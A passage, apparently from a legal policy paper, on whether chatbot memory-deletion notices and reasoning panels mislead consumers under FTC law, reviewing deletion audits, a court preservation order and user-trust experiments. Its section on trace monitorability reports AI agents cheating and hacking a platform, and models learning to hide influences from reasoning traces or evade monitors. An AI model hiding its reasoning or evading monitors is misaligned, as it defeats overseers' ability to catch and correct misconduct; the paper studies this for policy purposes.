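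Suppose she finds the saved memory on June 20 and deletes that as well. OpenAI may keep a log of the deleted memory until July 20 for safety and debugging. If she had left on the setting that lets OpenAI use her chats to improve its models, it may already have trained on the first chat, and deleting that chat would not undo the training.

The delete button worked as intended on the first chat. It would mislead her only if she thought it meant ChatGPT no longer had the fact, which is how some people in earlier research understood deletion.

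Other companies have different rules. Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps* says that deleting a Gemini chat also deletes content the user created in it, such as documents, along with the related entries in the account's activity record. Google also deletes Gemini activity after 18 months by default, whereas OpenAI keeps an ordinary chat until someone deletes it. A user who learned what "delete" does in Gemini could easily be wrong about what happens to her files in ChatGPT.

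Anthropic tries to avoid the problem by keeping subjects such as health or beliefs out of Claude's memory by default, though users can allow Claude to store them. But Claude can also search a user's previous conversations when asked, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. It could therefore retrieve an illness mentioned in an old chat, as long as that chat still exists, even if it never stored the illness in memory.

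#### What the deletion tests found

After deleting both the chats and the saved memories, Jarin and colleagues waited 48 hours and repeated their questions. ChatGPT still gave the correct fact in 26.7% of its answers, compared with 35.0% when the researchers had deleted only the chats. Copilot's rate fell only slightly, from 24.8% to 23.8%. Claude's fell from 10.1% to 0.6% and Gemini's from 10.3% to zero, even though the Gemini accounts lacked the option to delete all memories described in Google's instructions. ChatGPT is unlikely to have guessed the facts it repeated, which included a history of ulcerative colitis, a work visa approval and an estrangement from the user's parents.

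The audit shows that someone could use every delete control ChatGPT offered and still have the chatbot repeat her medical history two days later. It covered only two invented people on free accounts, and it doesn't show that OpenAI broke its published schedule, which allows 30 days. The company also warns that deletion can take time to spread through its systems. But if a confirmation reads "deleted" and mentions no delay, the FTC could argue that reasonable users expect the chatbot to stop using the fact immediately.

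Telling the chatbot to forget something appears to be less reliable than using the controls. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) reports that asking ChatGPT to forget a fact did not remove it. Deleting the message that contained the fact was not enough either, because the model's other replies in the same chat could repeat or paraphrase it. According to CJR, when Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology used memory settings in 2025, the systems sometimes deleted a memory on request and sometimes brought a deleted one back.

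A chatbot can also stop disclosing a fact that it still stores. *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (Ramesh, 2026) studied this in Google's Gemma 3 models, using an experimental memory that allowed the entries from one exchange to be removed. The model disclosed fewer of the deleted answers after this removal than when it was only told to forget. But a statistical attack could still distinguish the edited memory from one that had never contained the exchange, probably because the exchange had influenced later entries. A model's statement that it has forgotten something is therefore very weak evidence of deletion.

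### The court order to keep deleted chats

OpenAI kept users' deleted chats under a court order for several months in 2025. The New York Times and other news organizations were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's output records as evidence. In January, a magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymize the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI did not say whether it would. On May 13, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", including data that users had asked it to delete.

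OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its privacy commitments. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported that the district judge, Sidney Stein, declined to reverse it in June. He thought it permissible to infer that some users would want to delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap (2025), wrote in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* that the order covered users of the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, but not Enterprise or Edu customers. OpenAI stored the chats separately and allowed only a small legal and security team to see them. A user who deleted a chat in July 2025 would have seen it disappear as usual, while OpenAI kept a copy with no set deletion date.

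The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which the parties agreed to and the judge approved in October, ended OpenAI's duty to preserve new data as of September 26, 2025. OpenAI had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also still had to preserve new output from accounts linked to website domains listed by the news organizations. In July 2026 the news organizations asked the court to sanction OpenAI, accusing it of deleting ChatGPT logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*.

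Obeying a court order is not deceptive, and OpenAI's retention rules allow for legal obligations. The FTC would have had a better argument that the delete control omitted important information. Lightcap's explanation is dated June 5, 23 days after the order, and it appeared on OpenAI's website, not beside the button. Someone deciding whether to type in a diagnosis might well have wanted to know that she could not have it erased. No regulator is known to have brought such a case.

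### Checking users' complaints

Chatbot users complain online that memories they deleted have come back, or that the system knows more than it lists. Jarin and colleagues cite a 2025 Reddit post that offers readers a prompt to expose what ChatGPT is supposedly hiding. Nobody has verified most of these complaints, and many could have innocent explanations. The user may have mentioned the fact in another chat, or the model may have invented its account of its memory.

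To confirm that a deleted memory had come back, an auditor would give an account a distinctive invented fact, such as an odd name for a pet, then delete it everywhere the company's instructions mention. After the full 30 days, the auditor would ask about the pet in a new chat. A second account that had never received the name would show how often the chatbot guesses it. The auditor would need many accounts and would ask only one question in each, because a reply that repeats the name puts it in a new chat, from which the system could learn it again.

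The opposite complaint is that the chatbot confirmed a save but the memory isn't there. The auditor could request the account's data and look for the bio tool's record, as Dash and colleagues did. If there is no record and the only confirmation was "I'll remember that", the model's statement was false. If there is no record but the interface displayed "Memory updated", the company's notice was false. If the record exists but the memory is gone, the system may have removed or rewritten it later. OpenAI's dreaming revises memories over time, and Anthropic gave Claude users until September 9, 2026 to export their old memories in case the new system had lost something. The bio records may not cover what dreaming writes in the background, so this check works best for saved memories.

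None of these tests can prove that a company has erased anything. Questioning a chatbot can show that it still uses a fact, but not whether the company still stores it. While the preservation order was in force, for example, ChatGPT could have shown no knowledge of a deleted chat when an auditor asked about it, even though OpenAI still had the chat in a separate store.

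## Whether the displays change what users believe and do

A false display violates Section 5 only if it is also material. The FTC can probably presume materiality for a notice such as "Memory deleted", which is close to an express claim. For the strong reading of a reasoning panel, the FTC may need evidence that such panels change people's behavior.

### Trust, acceptance and purchase

Most of the available experiments measure trust or acceptance. Biswas and Lin distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a choice. The mattress buyer might trust the chatbot more after seeing the panel and still buy the first mattress. She might also follow the recommendation without trusting it much, because she is tired of shopping.

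The law treats these outcomes differently. A higher trust rating only suggests that people might act differently. Accepting an answer is conduct, which can be enough for the FTC even without a purchase. European and British law require a transactional decision. Buying a mattress the chatbot recommended would count, but accepting its answer to a history question probably would not. Deciding to pay for the chatbot satisfies all of these tests.

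Most of the experiments also compare people who saw reasoning with people who saw none, whereas the FTC would want to know whether the buyer would have acted differently without the false belief. A panel might persuade her simply because it contains accurate facts about firmness, which would not show that she cared whether the list was complete. To test the effect of the false belief, researchers could show everyone the same panel, tell half of them that the brother's remark had tipped the recommendation, and count how many in each half still chose the second mattress. No known experiment has done this, so the existing results are only indirect evidence of materiality.

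### Do people accept more of the AI's answers?

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) asked 752 people to act as hiring managers. Participants studied ten past hiring decisions and then judged 40 invented candidates. For each candidate, they made an initial decision, saw the AI's recommendation and made a final decision, earning 7.5 cents each time they were right. In the first 20 rounds, participants and the AI had ratings for education and experience. In the last 20, participants also had a rating for personality fit, which the researchers told them the AI did not have.

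One group saw only a spinner with the words "AI is thinking" before each recommendation. The other groups also saw brief or extensive reasoning, which the researchers condensed from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro output. In the last 20 rounds, final decisions matched the AI's recommendation 77.3% of the time without reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning, so showing reasoning added about one agreement in every 25 decisions. The increase was smaller in the first 20 rounds, from 88.7% without reasoning to 90.0% with brief reasoning and 90.7% with extensive reasoning.

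The mattress buyer is in a similar position if she knows something the chatbot doesn't, such as how each mattress felt in the shop. The experiment suggests that a panel would make her slightly more likely to set that knowledge aside. Every group knew the AI was "thinking", so the difference came from the displayed sentences. This helps a case based on the panel's text, but it doesn't show whether the panel's label affects anyone.

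The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title that reasoning "crowds out" human knowledge. The personality rating improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points in the group without reasoning and by 15.0 points in the group with extensive reasoning. But the smaller improvement could result from higher accuracy at the start rather than lower accuracy at the end, and the researchers say that reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first 20 rounds. The task was also artificial, since a simple formula determined whom to hire.

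People also accept more of an AI's answers when the answers come with explanations. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people obscure factual questions, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. Participants saw answers from an imaginary AI, some with a paragraph explaining the answer. When the answers came without sources, the explanations raised agreement with correct answers from 67.2% to 78.2% and with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. Agreement with wrong answers was high because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.

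The explanations also made participants less likely to say they would ask a follow-up question. When the answer was correct and had no sources, 71.4% said they were likely to ask one if they saw no explanation, compared with 28.2% if they saw one. The figures for wrong answers were similar. This could matter to the FTC as much as agreement, because a buyer who stops asking questions has changed how she uses the product. However, participants only said what they would do, and they could not question Theta.

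The explanations in this study gave reasons to believe an answer was right, but were not presented as a record of how the AI had reached it. The results therefore apply more directly to reasons given in the chatbot's answer than to the panel above it.

By contrast, clickable sources without an explanation raised agreement with correct answers to 73.4% and lowered agreement with wrong ones to 68.2%. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source, and some wrote that just having sources made an answer more credible. A list of sources can evidently influence people who don't open it, which would help the FTC show that a false "Searched these sources" list was material.

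### The false-trust study

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) concludes that reasoning traces lead users to accept an AI's answers whether or not the answers are correct. The study's figures support only half of that conclusion, so a company's lawyers would probably challenge it first.

The researchers recruited high school graduates and gave each of them eight difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. DeepSeek R1 had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and could earn 25 cents per correct judgment. There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other four saw the answer with one addition, which was R1's full trace, a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer written afterwards,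 or arguments for and against the answer.

Because half the answers were wrong, the share of wrong answers that people accepted can be calculated from the paper's figures for accuracy (the share of all judgments that were right) and recall (the share of correct answers that people accepted). Suppose a group judges 100 correct and 100 wrong answers. With a trace, accuracy was 60.4%, so 120.8 of the 200 judgments would be right. Recall was 76.0%, so 76 of those would be acceptances of correct answers. The other 44.8 would be rejections of wrong answers, which leaves 55.2 wrong answers that people accepted.

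For the group that saw only the answer, the same calculation gives 107.6 right judgments. Subtracting the 60.9 correct answers they accepted leaves 46.7 rejections per 100 wrong answers, so they accepted 53.3% of the wrong answers.

The paper also reports acceptance of wrong answers directly, in a separate table. Those figures differ from the calculated ones by little more than a percentage point.

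| What participants saw | Accuracy | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted, calculated | Wrong answers accepted, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 53.8% | 60.9% | 53.3% | 54.2% |
| Full trace | 60.4% | 76.0% | 55.2% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 56.2% | 64.6% | 52.2% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 58.3% | 75.0% | 58.4% | 58.0% |
| Arguments on both sides | 60.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 46.9% |

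Showing people a trace raised their acceptance of correct answers by about 15 percentage points and left their acceptance of wrong answers almost unchanged, so on these figures it helped them slightly overall. The headline claim fits the one-sided argument better, since people who saw that argument accepted more answers, both correct and wrong.

The paper's own measure of "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, also contradicts the claim that traces increase it. Using the directly reported figures, people who saw a trace would accept about 129 of 200 answers, 54 of them wrong, for a false trust rate of 42%. People who saw the answer alone would accept about 115, again with 54 wrong, or 47%. The answer-only group had the highest false trust of the five groups. Palod and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and attribute it to the participants' limited knowledge of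 the subjects, but that limitation applied to every group.

The sample is too small to support firm conclusions. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so a difference between two groups has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, even if every judgment is independent. The seven-point benefit of showing both sides could easily be due to chance. The increase in accepted correct answers is just outside the margin, but each participant contributed four of those judgments, so the true margin is wider. The researchers describe the rise in false trust as significant, but the main text reports no significance tests.

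The FTC would not need the headline claim to show materiality, because a trace that makes people accept more correct answers still changes their conduct. But a company that shows only summaries could point out that the summary group behaved much like the group that saw only the answer.

Some evidence also suggests that participants used the reasoning trace to make up their minds. They accepted 86.7% of answers when they rated the trace helpful and 35.6% when they did not. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between groups, because someone who has already accepted an answer may rate the trace helpful for that reason.

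### Higher trust without better results

Summaries of a chatbot's reasoning can make people trust it more without helping them perform better. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) had 559 people solve ten reasoning problems in the style of the American law school admission test. Participants could chat with an AI but didn't know it was right on only five of the problems. One group saw just the AI's answers, one saw a summary of its reasoning with each answer, and one saw a full reasoning trace first and had to press a button to reveal the answer.

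People who saw summaries of the reasoning rated their trust at 3.83 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.61 for those who saw only answers. The two groups solved about the same number of problems, 6.11 and 6.18 respectively. Both groups used GPT-5, so the comparison is a fair test of the summaries, except that the people who saw them also had to answer extra questions about the reasoning.

The full-trace group did worse, solving 5.46 problems on average, but estimated that they had solved 7.91, almost exactly what the answer-only group estimated. The full-trace group also used a different model, gpt-oss-20b, because GPT-5 does not reveal its full trace. Fernandes and colleagues chose problems on which the two models gave equally good answers, but the models' explanations could still have differed in quality. The button was another difference between the groups. The experiment can't separate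 the effects of the trace's length, the model that wrote it and the delay before the answer, so it doesn't establish that long traces confuse people and make them overconfident.

The summary result is more relevant to the mattress panel, and it is mixed. A summary can improve people's opinion of a chatbot, but a company would reply that the gain, about a fifth of a point on a questionnaire, did not change what participants did. The FTC could argue that a more trusted chatbot is easier to sell, but the experiment did not test that.

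*To Believe or Not To Believe*, a 2026 study, found that people who received an AI-written explanation both accepted more AI answers and trusted the AI more than people who received only the source document. But they did not trust the explanation itself more than the document. A display may therefore increase users' trust in a chatbot even if they have no special confidence in the displayed content.

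Preferences are an even less reliable guide to behavior. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six ways of presenting an answer from GPT-5, including the answer alone, ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and a plan followed by its execution. The 50 participants, recruited through announcements in university classes, said how much they would rely on each format and looked for errors the researchers had planted in some of the reasoning.

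The step-by-step format received the highest reliance rating, 4.04 out of 5, and the bare answer received the lowest, 3.32. With the step-by-step format, participants also located 95.5% of the planted errors and wrongly reported an error in 7.7% of sound traces. Participants liked the planned format best overall, although with it they located 57.1% of the errors and wrongly reported an error in 19.2% of sound traces.

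That preference was slight, at 13 votes to 11. The planted errors also covered more subjects in some formats than in others. Most importantly for materiality, every final answer was correct, so the experiment couldn't show whether any format led people to accept wrong answers. It measured reliance by asking people what they would do.

Better organization can still make reasoning more attractive to users. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) divided reasoning into steps that users could check and correct, and reports that people found it more useful and easier to use than the standard kind. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to make displayed reasoning look orderly. If they advertise that quality to sell subscriptions, their marketing could be evidence of materiality.

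### Whether people respond to the content of the reasoning

A company might argue that users don't rely on the reasoning panel when they judge an answer. Researchers can test that defense by changing the reasoning while keeping the answer the same.

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, showed 68 people an AI's answers to fact-checking questions, with sound or flawed reasoning. One question was whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The AI always answered no, but its flawed reasoning placed Miami in California before reaching the right conclusion. Across the questions, participants accepted 94% of the answers with sound reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning.

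The reasoning therefore affected some decisions, though most people accepted the answer either way. Many probably knew where Miami is, and several participants wrote that they relied more on the reasoning when they knew little about the subject. The mattress buyer has less prior knowledge, so the panel might influence her more.

One participant's comment is especially useful to the FTC: "It shows me if the answer it provided is hiding any context." This person was using the display to check for omissions, which is the use an incomplete trace is least suited to. The comment is an example of how the strong reading could affect what someone does, though a single comment can't establish how common this use is.

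Participants also accepted more answers when the AI ended by saying it was certain (96%) than when it said nothing about certainty (91%) or ended by saying it was unsure (84%). It made no significant difference whether the reasoning appeared immediately, after a delay or only on request. But each of those three groups had only 22 or 23 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

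In a larger experiment, confident wording from an AI cut the odds that people would report an error by about 40% compared with neutral wording, but it did not measurably change their agreement or trust. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) showed each of 800 people one picture, a short description of a situation and an AI's judgment of whether the behavior was morally acceptable. The AI's reasoning was either sound or contained a planted flaw.

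The results may differ from those of the fact-checking experiment because the researchers varied confidence in different ways. Sun and colleagues added a direct statement about certainty, and each participant saw all three versions, which made the contrast noticeable. Park and colleagues changed words such as "may" and "clearly" within the reasoning, and each participant saw only one version. People also tend to have their own views on moral questions, and more confident wording may not change those views.

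The type of flaw mattered too. Participants reported an error in 69.0% of cases when the reasoning contradicted itself and in 66.3% when it contained an invented detail, but in only 39.4% when it omitted an important step. Even when the reasoning was sound, 15.5% reported an error, so some of those who reported one in the omission cases had probably not noticed the missing step. Participants did not report an error in most omission cases, even though the researchers had asked everyone directly whether the reasoning contained one.

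The omission in the mattress panel would probably be harder to spot than the one in the experiment, where the missing step left a gap in the argument. The panel's argument about firmness and return policies is complete without the brother, so the buyer has no reason to look for him in it. Kim and colleagues found that people accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent, but an omission leaves no contradiction to notice.

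Someone who misses an omission cannot react to it, so an omission can be material even if the buyer shows no sign of being influenced. The panel's failure to mention her brother was material if she bought the second mattress because she didn't know his remark had mattered, but immaterial if she would have bought it anyway. To distinguish the two cases, the researchers would have had to tell people about the flaw and let them decide again, which they did not do in these experiments. Park and colleagues also had no group that saw a judgment without any reasoning, so they can't say how much the reasoning itself contributed.

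### Purchases and subscriptions

No known experiment has tested whether a reasoning panel makes people subscribe to a chatbot, keep paying for one or buy something it recommends. The nearest evidence is about how a chatbot delivers its answer.

In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied compar:IA, a French government website where visitors ask two anonymous chatbots a question and vote for the better answer. From March 2026, when a chatbot had already answered the same opening question, the site randomly either generated a new answer, which appeared on screen as the model wrote it, or displayed a stored answer almost instantly. Many of the stored texts appeared both ways, so the researchers could compare identical answers.

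Across 265 such texts, an answer won 57% of its votes when people watched it appear gradually and 29% when it appeared all at once, not counting ties. Voters also described the instant version as less complete and more often incorrect, although the words were the same. These were visitors to a public website choosing between two chatbots, which is closer to a purchase than filling in a trust questionnaire. But they were not paying, and they saw only the answer, without a separate panel of reasoning.

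One possible explanation is the labor illusion, the tendency to value a service more when its work is visible. As Chen, Zhu and Zheng recount, Buell and Norton found in 2011 that users of a simulated travel website valued it more when they watched it search, even though the results were identical. Searching more sites did not increase the perceived value.

If reasoning panels have the same effect, an animated "Thinking" panel with no working text behind it could win customers for a chatbot that does less computation than its rivals. That would be good evidence that a false claim about work is material, but poor evidence about the strong reading, because people may value the appearance of effort without believing that the panel lists every decisive consideration. Perceived effort may also not explain the French data, since text may simply be easier to follow when it appears gradually. The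 researchers could not tell the two explanations apart.

Statements about how an AI works may also affect people's willingness to buy. In *The effects of human training data (HTD) explanation on purchase intention*, Dharmaputri, Nyilasy and colleagues (2026) predicted that people would be more willing to buy an AI product if the seller explained what human data it had learned from. They report that the first of their four experiments supported this. One example was a ready-made meal developed by an AI that had learned from millions of people's tastes. The experiments measured intentions to buy, and the statements described the AI's training, not its reasons for a particular answer.

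Researchers could measure how much money a reasoning panel is worth to users with the method described in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026). Participants received a fixed sum and bid for the chance to use an AI tool on a task that paid 50 cents for success. The researchers then drew a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the drawn price and used the tool. A low bid could not reduce the price, but it could make participants miss the tool at a price they were willing to pay, so they had a reason to bid what it was worth to them.

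In a version for reasoning panels, one group would bid for a chatbot with a panel and another for the same chatbot without one. A third group would bid for the chatbot with the panel after being told that the panel often leaves out considerations that decide the answer. If the third group bid less than the first, that would be direct evidence that completeness matters to customers, without the ambiguity of existing subscription prices.

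### Disclosure of personal information

Memory displays might affect a different kind of conduct, how much people tell the chatbot.

The best available experiment, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), tests memory itself. The Google DeepMind team had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For one group, the chatbot received summaries of the previous days' conversations. For another, it received a profile based on a survey the participant had completed beforehand. For the control group, it started afresh each day.

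Memory had little effect on most outcomes. Compared with the control group, people whose chatbot remembered them did not feel closer to it, report sharing more intimate information, or feel more regret about what they shared. In a task at the end, they accepted somewhat more of the plausible suggestions for using a household object, but no more of the impossible ones.

The number of disclosures in what participants typed rose in every group over the five days, by about 0.16 per session in the control group and 0.25 in the memory group. Over the whole study, the memory group averaged 3.34 and the control group 3.04, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. The count was exploratory, so the faster rise may not appear in another study. It is still worth investigating because participants' own reports showed no such difference, which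 suggests that a survey could miss a change in how much users reveal.

These results are weak evidence about memory notices. The researchers varied whether the chatbot remembered, not what the screen displayed about its memory. Participants had also agreed to discuss their relationships for pay, so they may have disclosed things they would normally keep to themselves. A notice could influence someone even if memory doesn't, for example by reassuring her that a fact she regrets sharing is gone.

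In a direct test, participants would tell a chatbot about a harmless invented illness, delete that memory, and see either "Memory deleted" or a notice explaining that the chatbot might still use old conversations. The chatbot would then ask which medicines they take, and researchers would count how many people in each group answered as the invented patient. Using an invented patient would protect participants' privacy but might make them less cautious, so finding no difference between the groups would not prove that real users ignore the notice.

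The FTC may not need such a test if it can presume that a false deletion notice is material. The company could try to rebut the presumption with evidence that users disclose just as much when they know deletion is incomplete, but we know of no published study of that kind.

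## Whether warnings, better displays or liability would help

Even if the FTC won a case over the mattress panel, users might not get a more accurate display. The company could correct the label, but it could also remove the panel or train its model to write traces that look better. For this reason, proponents of a third view accept that the mismatch is real but argue that liability for showing imperfect reasoning could leave everyone knowing less about what AI systems do.

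### Why researchers value readable traces

A developer can use a model's trace to detect misbehavior that the answer conceals. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes monitors that scan the trace and flag suspicious passages, so that the developer can block an action or review it. When a model cheats on a task or manipulates data, the trace often shows this explicitly, with phrases such as "Let's hack".

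When a hard task requires a long enough chain of reasoning, a standard model has to write some of it out. Information moves up through the model's layers as it computes each token, and a result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes it down and reads it again. On easier tasks, the model may write out its reasoning only by habit, which training can change. A trace can therefore be valuable to a safety team and still omit a simple influence such as the brother's remark.

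Recent models have made researchers more worried about losing the ability to monitor models' reasoning traces. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) discusses an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said its trace monitor would probably have caught the activity, but the monitor wasn't running. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra, whose traces are harder to monitor than its predecessors', can complete far more tasks without a trace. The press has reported that the model has a looped design, which would help explain this, but OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed the design. Google DeepMind describes its Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging" to monitor than earlier models, but says its traces are still legible and informative.

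### How rewarding appearances can spoil a trace

Developers often train reasoning models by grading only the final answer. This training doesn't reward a respectable-looking reasoning trace, which is one reason the trace may contain things the answer would not.

Suppose a chatbot company loses a lawsuit and starts deducting points during training whenever a reasoning trace says that a relative's opinion decided a recommendation. The model can avoid the penalty either by no longer letting such opinions sway it or by still being swayed and leaving them out of the trace. The grader scores only the text, so it rewards both equally.

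In the earlier hint-test example, a hint changed 200 answers and 50 of the traces mentioned it, for a score of 25%. If the model learned to leave the hint out of its traces, the hint might still change 200 answers but appear in only five traces. The score would fall to 2.5%, and readers of the traces would see fewer signs of a problem. Davies and Bearman warn of the same effect in safety training, where penalizing particular content can teach a model to hide a bad intention without giving it up.

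A company can also create this pressure by accident. Korbak and colleagues point out that people who can see the traces when they rate answers may prefer answers with attractive traces. Even if they see only the answers, training the model to write pleasing answers can affect its traces, because the same parts of the model may produce both.

Some models might not need retraining, because they can already change their traces when told to. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is substantially better at this than GPT-5.6 Sol. Google DeepMind found no such improvement in Gemini 4 Argon over Gemini 3.1 Pro, after accounting for the length of the traces. Davies and Bearman note that a model that can control its trace won't necessarily hide anything. But according to *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026), controllable traces can be less informative even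 if nobody has trained the model to evade a monitor.

Other recent work shows that training on traces doesn't have to make them worse. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training models to be easier to monitor worked in several settings and came with more faithful traces. It is unclear whether the gains would survive further training or a model's attempts to evade monitoring. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) is fairly reassuring about training models to reason more efficiently, though it did not cover long tasks in which a model acts as an agent. The main danger is therefore rewarding a trace for how it looks, which a company worried about lawsuits has an obvious reason to do.

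### Would liability make companies less open?

Korbak and colleagues considered whether developers should show reasoning traces to users, who could then report problems. They made no recommendation, because visible traces might create pressure to make the reasoning "look safe" and to avoid ordinary legal and reputational risks. A company could cite this passage in defending against an FTC case, but it concerns showing users the trace itself, and the large American companies mostly show summaries.

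No enforcement action prompted those companies to withhold their raw traces. *Beyond Training* (2026), which surveyed vendors' documentation in May, recorded an Anthropic setting that displayed the full thinking text. Anthropic's current guide says no setting reveals the raw trace, so either the company has become less open or the setting applied only to older models. DeepSeek has more openness to lose from liability because it publishes its traces. Asimov's Addendum recounts that users liked seeing the traces of DeepSeek's R1 so much that Western companies came under pressure to reveal their own models' reasoning. If DeepSeek removed its traces to avoid lawsuits, users would lose a feature they valued and outside researchers would lose a source of data.

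However, safety monitoring doesn't depend on public display. A company can keep the raw trace for its own monitoring and show users an accurately labelled summary. Davies and Bearman recommend giving raw traces to qualified outsiders, such as accredited researchers and governments, but don't ask companies to publish them. Developers have already shared internal models and their raw traces under agreed terms in a pilot risk assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The mattress buyer might get little from the raw text anyway. When OpenAI published excerpts from its agents' traces in a report on misconduct, it added plain-language interpretations, presumably because the originals were hard to read.

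The effect of liability would also depend on what the law punished. If a court penalized the company for promising a complete account in its panel, the easiest remedy would be a more modest label, which requires no training. A penalty for embarrassing content in a trace might instead lead the company to train the model to stop writing such things. An FTC order could target only the first kind of violation by prohibiting the company from misrepresenting what its display shows, without requiring the trace to be complete.

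A narrow order would still leave companies some reasons for secrecy. Plaintiffs could demand stored traces as evidence, as the news organizations did with ChatGPT's logs, so a company might store less. Plaintiffs could also cite published test results in a complaint, and a company that expected this might stop publishing them or stop running the tests. Such disclosures are voluntary, and OpenAI's admission about GPT-6 Astra drew considerable scrutiny, including from a US senator. Davies and Bearman recommend what companies should report, including a set of faithfulness tests, and found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each omit at least some of it.

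An accurate label would remove much of that risk. If a panel warns that it may omit considerations, a report that traces often omit decisive ones supports the label, whereas it would contradict a claim to give the reasons for an answer. Sayyed suggests that the FTC's proposal on AI accuracy include a safe harbor, meaning protection from liability, for accurate factual disclosures. Extending the safe harbor to reasoning displays would give companies a reason to keep measuring what traces omit.

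### What US law asks of a disclosure

The FTC's *.com Disclosures* (2013), a staff guide to online advertising, says that a disclosure can qualify a claim that would otherwise mislead, but "cannot cure a false claim". If the disclosure contradicts a material claim, the company has to change the claim. The guide isn't binding, and it was written for advertisements, but the principle comes from the general law of deception.

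Under this approach, a note beside the reasoning panel saying that it may omit some factors could be enough, because the note limits what "Thinking" conveys. A note under "Memory deleted" saying that the chatbot may still use the same fact from old chats is less likely to be enough. If users take "Memory deleted" to mean that the chatbot no longer has the fact, the note contradicts that message, and the company should reword the message itself.

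Fine print fails because people form an impression before they reach it, and many never read it. The FCC, the US communications regulator, explains that accurate text may not correct a misleading headline, since reasonable consumers may glance only at the headline. Sayyed thinks the disclosure standard in the FTC's proposal follows settled law and cites a line of cases going back to 1962. In one, Removatron v. FTC (1989), a federal appeals court held that a seller's disclaimers must be prominent and unambiguous enough to change what its claims appear to mean.

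For online advertisements, the FTC advises companies to build a limitation into the claim where practical and otherwise to place it as close to the claim as possible. Companies should write the limitation in plain language, show it before the customer decides, and repeat it if necessary. If a company relies on a link, it should make clear why the linked information matters and monitor how many people click. A company shouldn't run an advertisement that can't clearly fit a necessary disclosure, even if the reason is a small screen. The ultimate test is whether consumers actually get the information.

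The FTC has also challenged television advertisements whose disclosures appeared too briefly. A warning inside a reasoning panel that closes after a few seconds could have the same defect. A single notice when the user first opens the app could have it too, because the panel reappears with every answer.

### Whether warnings change what people do

A disclosure can meet the legal standard and still have little effect on behavior. The best available experiment on uncertainty warnings, *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), found a real but limited effect. Its 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. All of them could use the internet, and most could also see answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half of the questions. For some participants, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person warning such as "I'm not sure, but". Others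 saw impersonal warnings such as "There is uncertainty, but".

| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without warnings | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI answers, half with first-person warnings | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI answers, half with impersonal warnings | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person warnings made a statistically significant difference. They raised accuracy by about nine percentage points, almost to the level of people who had no AI. The last agreement figure is a baseline, the rate at which people reached the AI's answer without seeing it.

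People in the first-person group accepted the AI's wrong answers 56.4% of the time when it gave no warning, and still accepted them 48.0% of the time when it did. With warnings, accuracy on the questions the AI got right fell only slightly, from 92.2% to 89.2%. The researchers treat this breakdown as exploratory.

First-person warnings also reduced people's willingness to use the system, from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. A company that adds an effective warning may therefore lose some business, which helps explain why it might not add one voluntarily. A few participants thought the AI expressed uncertainty to protect itself from blame, and people who read a warning that way may learn to ignore it.

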